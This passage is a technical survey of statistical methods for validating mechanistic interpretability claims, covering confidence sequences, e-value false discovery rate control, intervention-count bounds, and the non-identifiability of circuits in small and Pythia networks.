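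Researchers also watch results as they arrive and may stop when a score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of all containing the true score. If the number of interventions is fixed in advance, 738 are enough to estimate IIA to within 5 percentage points, but the simplest confidence sequence needs about 4,200. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that accounts for how much the results vary reduced the number of interventions needed to certify a score by a factor of 10 to 30.

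The same framework lets a researcher sample suspected failures more heavily without biasing the final score, because it gives less weight to interventions sampled more often than originally planned. If at least half the sampling follows the original plan, no result counts for more than twice its normal weight.

Those guarantees cover one claim that a researcher checks repeatedly. A researcher testing many claims can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. One method uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no real effect. For $N$ hypotheses and a target rate $\alpha$, the e-BH procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th-largest e-value is at least $N/(k\alpha)$ and accepts the top $k$ claims. With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, the first four thresholds are 100, 50, 33 and 25. If the four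 largest e-values are 120, 60, 40 and 10, the researcher accepts three claims. The guarantee holds even if the tests depend on one another, as tests of heads in the same network usually do.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on this work for searches in which each new hypothesis about a model's behaviour can depend on earlier results. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) covers the general case where hypotheses arrive one after another and nobody knows how many there will be. The same statistics could apply to activation interventions, which neither paper studies, if researchers can construct valid e-values for them.

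He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many interventions a claim about a network must cost. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence per intervention that distinguishes the network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. An experiment with error rate $\alpha$ that is sure to confirm a true claim then needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

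interventions on average. If $D^*$ is 0, no number is enough. For the claim that patching some set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, with a true success rate of $\mu$, the evidence per intervention is

$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{0.9} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{0.1}.$$

At the 5% level, certification takes at least about 180 interventions if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, most of them with about as many interventions as they had predicted. Each certificate establishes that a score is above or below a threshold, but not the reason for the score.

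### How many explanations can pass?

A score can be far above chance and still fit several explanations. In statistics, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

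They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

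Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations. These networks are tiny, so these counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model allows, but Méloux and colleagues saw no sign that the problem disappears in larger networks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

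The totals do overstate how many explanations really disagree. Méloux and colleagues list the successful algorithms for another XOR network, and two of them are

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big).$$

Both alignments use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each neuron counts as true, so they make identical predictions for every swap. Other alignments place the same gate in different neurons, which is a real difference in location. The 85 circuits passed only a test of accuracy when run alone, and a completeness test might have rejected some of them.

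### When two circuits describe one mechanism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which neither of two perfect circuits is the whole mechanism. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, both copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The table compares the network with three circuits, each of which sets any component it leaves out to 0:

| | $X=1$ | $X=0$ | $X=0$, A set to 1 | $X=0$, B set to 1 |
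|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest would leave a tie between {A} and {B} and discard the only circuit that also predicts the results of the interventions. In this example, two more interventions are enough to decide between the circuits, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough.

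Published explanations can conflict in a similar way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits mean different computations in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of unrelated words and then repeated its beginning, and the model had to continue the sequence by copying. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC to find three circuits for each of five frequency conditions in each of five models, 75 in total.

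The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. This variation is the natural null model for comparing frequencies, because a difference between two circuits means little if searches under the same condition also differ.

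A negative result like this needs evidence that the tests could have found a difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of them, ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own frequency only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

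Two different circuits can perform well on each other's prompts. Circuits {A} and {B}, for example, both work on every ordinary input but use different components. The shared connections are better evidence of a common mechanism, because the same parts account for most of the behavior at every frequency. Two circuits are rival explanations when they predict different results for an intervention and each is proposed as a description of the whole mechanism. If each is proposed only as sufficient, both can be right.

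A difference in the number of heads needed is also weak evidence of a different mechanism. He et al. found that GPT-2 small needs three heads to pass their IOI patching test 90% of the time, while five similar models that differ only in their random seed need two. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five need three. In the same network, a pair of heads that succeeds 92% of the time meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one.

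### Prompts on which the features come apart

If a random network can't match the score, then training contributed to it. This doesn't show that the model uses the variable the researcher named, because training also produces artifacts that correlate with that variable. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature 4:mlp:961 could easily pass such a test, because a random network would probably contain nothing like it. Only sentences with two nouns revealed that the feature was an artifact.

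Testing on new prompts helps only if the correlated features differ in enough of them. If the subject and the nearest noun have the same grammatical number in 95% of source prompts, a direction that carries only the nearest noun's number will reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 95%, even on a random set of held-out prompts. On source prompts where the two nouns differ in number, its IIA will be close to 0.

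A researcher can choose prompts that separate several explanations at once. Suppose the base prompt is "The key next to the counter", and the patch copies the activation at the final position after a middle layer. The table shows the verb that each explanation predicts:

| Source prompt | Subject's number | First noun's number | Nearest noun's number | Subject ends in "-s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
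| The keys next to the counters | are | are | are | are |
| The keys next to the counter | are | are | is | are |
| The key next to the counters | is | is | are | is |
| Next to the counters, the key | is | are | is | is |
| The children next to the counter | are | are | is | is |

The first source prompt doesn't distinguish between any of the explanations, but the other four together distinguish every pair. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their frequency experiment on agreement, using prompts in which the noun between the subject and the verb always has the opposite number from the subject. A model that followed the nearest noun would get every prompt wrong. But because the two nouns always differ in number, these prompts can't rule out a model that reverses the nearest noun's number. They also can't distinguish following the subject from following the first noun.

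Matching can remove other correlations. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words in the copying task and matched their lengths across frequencies. Otherwise, an effect of length might have looked like an effect of frequency.

The formula from He and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Suppose that, on prompts where the source subject and the nearest noun differ in number, a patch makes the model follow the subject's number 90% of the time if the activation carries that number, and 10% of the time if it carries the noun's number. Each of these prompts then provides $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 = 1.76$ units of evidence, so as few as two interventions could distinguish the explanations at the 5% level. If only one prompt in 20 separates them and the researcher samples at random, the minimum rises to about 34.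 If no prompt separates them, $D^*$ is 0 and no number of interventions can distinguish them.

The researcher should keep some of these prompts out of training, because DAS may learn to satisfy the ones it trains on. Failure on the held-out prompts counts against the direction, but the model may still represent the subject's number along another direction. Success isn't conclusive either, because a direction that combines a signal for the subject's number with an unrelated way of changing the verb could give the right answer in all five rows of the table. These prompts can identify the feature that a patch transfers, but they don't show whether the model normally uses that feature to choose the verb.
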